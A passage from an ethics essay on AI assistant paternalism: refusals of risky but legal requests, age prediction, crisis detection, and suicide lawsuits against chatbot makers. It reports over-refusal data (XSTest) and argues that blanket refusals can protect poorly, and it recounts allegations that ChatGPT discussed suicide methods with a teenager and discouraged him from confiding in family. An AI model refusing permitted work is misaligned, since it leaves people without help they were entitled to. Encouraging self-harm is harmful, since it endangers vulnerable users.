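That standing is stronger for some businesses than for others. A publisher may choose what to print, but a telephone company generally has to connect its customers' calls whatever the content, because people depend on the line and often have no good substitute. A chat assistant composes its answers, which makes its maker more like a publisher, but people increasingly depend on it as they do on the telephone. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion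 people use standalone AI systems each month and that Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion. Someone who leaves a chat assistant for a search engine may therefore meet another language model with similar rules.

How much this matters depends on whether the systems refuse the same requests. Suppose five assistants each decline 20% of questions about risky but legal activities. If they refuse independently, the chance that all five decline a given question is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. If they all refuse the same questions, the chance is 20%. For companies that train on similar data, hire from the same pool of researchers and fear the same lawsuits, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

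OpenAI relies partly on competition to prevent this. Its rulebook gives developers who build apps on its models broad latitude to restrict their users, because OpenAI expects overly restrictive apps to lose customers. Competition helps if one firm is unusually timid, but not if every firm has the same reason to be. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also opposes concentrating control over AI in a few hands. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid topics in a way that, repeated at scale, might shut some viewpoints out of public life. That instruction makes sense only if many refusals together can have an effect that a single refusal can't.

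A refusal by one assistant is therefore not a veto, but refusals by all of them can amount to one when the person has no reasonable alternative. The woman who wants to fast is far from that situation, but a blind man who uses an assistant to read, shop and pay is much closer to it if the assistant won't order him a bottle of whisky and he can't easily get to a shop.

Even when a refusal wrongs nobody, it can be a poor way to protect people. Let *u* be the share of askers who fast anyway after a refusal and *w* the share who fast after getting help with a warning. Let *d* be the chance that a fast goes badly without good advice and *e* the chance with it. Refusing leaves fewer people hurt only if:

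*u* × *d* < *w* × *e*

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about fasting, and 600 would fast if it helped but only 400 if it refused. If good advice cuts the chance of serious harm from 2% to 1%, six people would be seriously harmed if the assistant helped and eight if it refused. Refusing would deter a third of the people who would have fasted, but leave the rest without the information a warning is supposed to give them. If it deterred two thirds, only four people would be seriously harmed.

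These figures group all the askers together. For someone with anorexia, a detailed plan may make things worse even if the assistant words the warning carefully. The best reply therefore depends on who is asking, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

### Judging people by what they type

A boxer trying to make weight, a monk and a 15-year-old with an eating disorder could all send the same question about fasting. The assistant can't see how thin any of them is. It has their message, perhaps some earlier conversations, and whatever they told the company when they signed up.

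The assistant could ask the user a question first. But OpenAI's rules on illicit requests forbid models to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to comply. OpenAI doesn't explain why there, but when help depends on the answer, people mostly learn which answer gets them help, much as fraud victims learn from fraudsters what to tell the bank. A question is more useful when the answer shapes the help. A pharmacist would ask, "Do you take any medicine for diabetes?", and the woman has every reason to answer honestly, because she gets a better warning if she does.

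Age is easier to define than competence, and developers now treat minors differently from adults. OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 rule out help with dangerous activities, substance misuse and attempts to hide harm, and encourage models to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI also asks for extra care with body image and disordered eating. So a 16-year-old who asked about a ten-day fast would probably get a refusal and some support, while an adult would get at least an explanation.

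At first these protections covered people who gave their age at sign-up or whose parents had linked accounts. In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict the age of other ChatGPT users from signals such as how old the account is and when the person is usually active. If the system wrongly treats an adult as a minor, she can restore full access by verifying her age, for example with a selfie sent to an outside company. For her the restriction is a block that she can override by giving up some privacy. Some adults with a question about fasting will accept the block rather than send a photograph.

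Mill's exception for children supports stricter treatment of minors, but age is only a rough proxy for the competence he had in mind. A sensible 17-year-old may understand the risks of fasting much better than a 30-year-old having a breakdown, and age prediction does not protect the 30-year-old.

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let a parent link an account with a teenager's, set quiet hours and switch off some features. Trained staff review signs that the teenager may be in acute distress, and the company may then notify the parent. Many teenagers would be safer as a result, but not the few who are distressed about the parent, because an alert could do them more harm than no alert. A good system would let reviewers choose another adult to notify in those cases, but the reviewers would have to learn about the danger at home from the same conversations.

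In 2025, OpenAI started routing sensitive parts of conversations with adults in distress to models that handled them better, whichever model the user had picked. ChatGPT discloses the switch if the user asks which model is active. The switch limits users' options little and probably gives them better replies. But users who don't think to ask won't know about it, and an on-screen notice would be easy to add.

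OpenAI has also treated risks to others and risks to users themselves differently when deciding whether to call the police. In August 2025 it said that it might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not then reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Mill would have approved of the distinction, though he might have worried about someone too distressed to reflect.

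The number of false alarms is a good reason to keep most crisis responses mild. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 who are at risk and 9,985 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. That is accurate enough for showing a kind message and a telephone number, but not for sending police to someone's door.

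### Needless refusals and harmful answers

According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that models reject has risen from almost zero in the first large language models to more than 97%. This rate doesn't measure whether models refuse too much, since a model that rejected everything would score 100%. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests for that with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6% outright.

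Those models are long out of date. The questions are also easier than the one about fasting, because a careful reader can tell from the words alone that they are harmless. Whether a model should plan someone's fast depends on facts about that person that aren't in the question. A model could score perfectly on both kinds of test and still treat the boxer and the girl with anorexia identically.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the earlier version. OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard, so the result doesn't mean that 9% of real ones go badly. The company also wrote the guidelines and ran the tests. The figures show that the model now follows those guidelines more often, but they don't measure how users fared afterwards.

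### The lawsuits over suicides

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who had died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use, which required a parent's permission and forbade users to get around its safeguards.

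Both accounts could be partly true, because an assistant can recommend a crisis line in one message and supply dangerous information in the next. If so, the hundred warnings would be a very weak defence. A warning leaves a person free to go ahead, but it doesn't make it right to help him, least of all when he is a child in distress. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That is particularly bad for someone in a crisis, who may talk to the assistant for hours because he is getting worse.

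The terms of use don't settle much morally either. They gave notice of OpenAI's rules, but a 16-year-old who clicked past them had not competently accepted the risk that the assistant would fail him.

In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing suicides or severe psychological harm. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, three of them adults aged 23, 26 and 48. If the allegations are accurate, better age checks would not have protected these adults. Respect for adults' autonomy does not excuse what the families describe either. Someone who believes that competent adults may decide to end their lives still has no reason to let a machine encourage them, since encouragement puts pressure on the decision, and a person in acute despair may not be competent to make it.

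An earlier case concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had grown attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. A federal judge declined in May 2025 to dismiss most of his mother's claims. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, which leaves open what a court would have found. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with other models it described as "legacy".

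These cases may push developers towards refusing more. A family can sue over a harmful answer, but people hardly ever sue because an assistant declined to discuss fasting and they then fasted unsafely. A company that considers only its legal costs will therefore refuse more often than is good for its users.

### Whether the machine can be the paternalist

When an assistant declines to plan the woman's fast, nobody at the company that made it has read her message, so it is not obvious whose judgement has replaced hers. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the AI system itself can be the paternalist.

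Kühler draws four conditions from Dworkin's definition of paternalism. The paternalist must act intentionally toward the person, have some notion of what is good for them, interfere with their liberty or autonomy, and do so without their consent. Because a health app has no intentions and no idea of the good, Kühler loosens the first two conditions. An AI health app pursues a goal and works out how to reach it. It also behaves as if it had a notion of the user's good, because it compares her data with a pattern of health that its programmers defined. It can interfere with her choices through what it suggests or omits, or more directly if someone connects it to her home or car.

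The condition about consent looks harder to meet, since the user installed the app. Kühler answers that agreeing to use an app in general isn't agreeing to each thing it does. If you let a friend give you advice whenever he likes, you could still complain if he hid good options from you because he thought they would harm you. An app that drops certain foods from its suggestions without saying so resembles that friend, and so does an assistant that silently leaves long fasts out of a list.

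A reviewer of Kühler's article objected that the real paternalist might be someone else, such as a health insurer that makes patients use the app. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch over a younger one, the parents may be acting paternalistically, but so is the older child, who decides when to step in.

Comparing the app to an older child is only partly convincing. The child has her own opinion of what is good for her brother, can tell her parents that they are too strict, and can feel ashamed if she bullies him. Kühler himself says that the app's notion of health comes from outside and that the app can't give reasons for it. If, as Cholbi holds, paternalism is wrong because one person thinks their judgement is better than another's, an app with no such belief can't commit that wrong, although its makers can commit it through the app. The seat-belt interlock also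 served a goal on the driver's behalf, but it would be odd to call the device itself paternalistic.

Kühler could answer that the interlock applied one fixed rule, whereas an AI system adapts its behaviour to each person. Chat assistants strengthen this answer, since OpenAI gives no example of a ten-day fast and the model has to apply general rules to it. But the woman needs somebody who can hear her complaint and change what the assistant does, and that is the company. Calling the assistant a paternalist is harmless as long as it doesn't excuse the company. In Kühler's example, the parents are still responsible for the child they left in charge.

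Kühler's distinction between weak and strong paternalism is more useful in practice. Weak paternalism interferes only with how people pursue their goals, as when a friend orders you a taxi because the bus would make you late for a concert. Strong paternalism interferes with the goals themselves, as when the friend keeps you from going because she thinks the concert is a waste of time. If the woman is fasting to lose weight, suggesting a safer diet corrects only her method. If she is fasting for her faith, the same suggestion does not serve her purpose. Kühler thinks health apps can't determine whether a user values health for itself or for the sake of something else, but a chat assistant can at least ask the woman why she wants to fast.

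### When an assistant may resist its user

Suppose she answers, and the assistant concludes that fasting conflicts with other things she cares about. Laukkonen and colleagues, who work at universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI developers have focused on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. That raises the question of when such a system may resist what a user says she wants.

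They reject satisfying every preference, however unsuitable, which they call naive relativism. They also reject as paternalistic a system that pushes users towards a narrow set of values and presents this as kindness. They argue that what matters is who chooses the goals. In "consented guidance", the user authorises the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper aims. In "technocratic imposition", somebody else defines or enforces those aims for her. People should be able to choose an assistant that just follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development.

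Advance consent also applies to conversation. If a man tells his assistant in January that he wants to drink less, and in March asks for the nearest wine shop, the assistant can remind him of what he said. If he replies that he remembers, it should tell him where the shop is, unless he had asked it to hold out longer. It should not hide the shop from the map unless he has agreed to that kind of help specifically, because he couldn't object to it. Even then, he should be able to find out that the assistant is doing it.

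OpenAI tells its models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. This default lies between guidance and imposition, because no user has authorised it but it must not override users' instructions. A user who asks for the facts without the encouragement should therefore get them. A mild default is easy to justify if people can notice it and switch it off.

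People sometimes describe their deeper aims badly, or discover while pursuing them that the aims were a mistake. Suppose the woman begins her fast and tells the assistant to keep her going if she weakens. On the sixth day she writes that she feels faint and wants to eat. She authorised it to argue with her if she was hungry or bored, not if she had symptoms of illness, so it should support her decision to stop and tell her to get medical help, including advice on how to start eating again safely.
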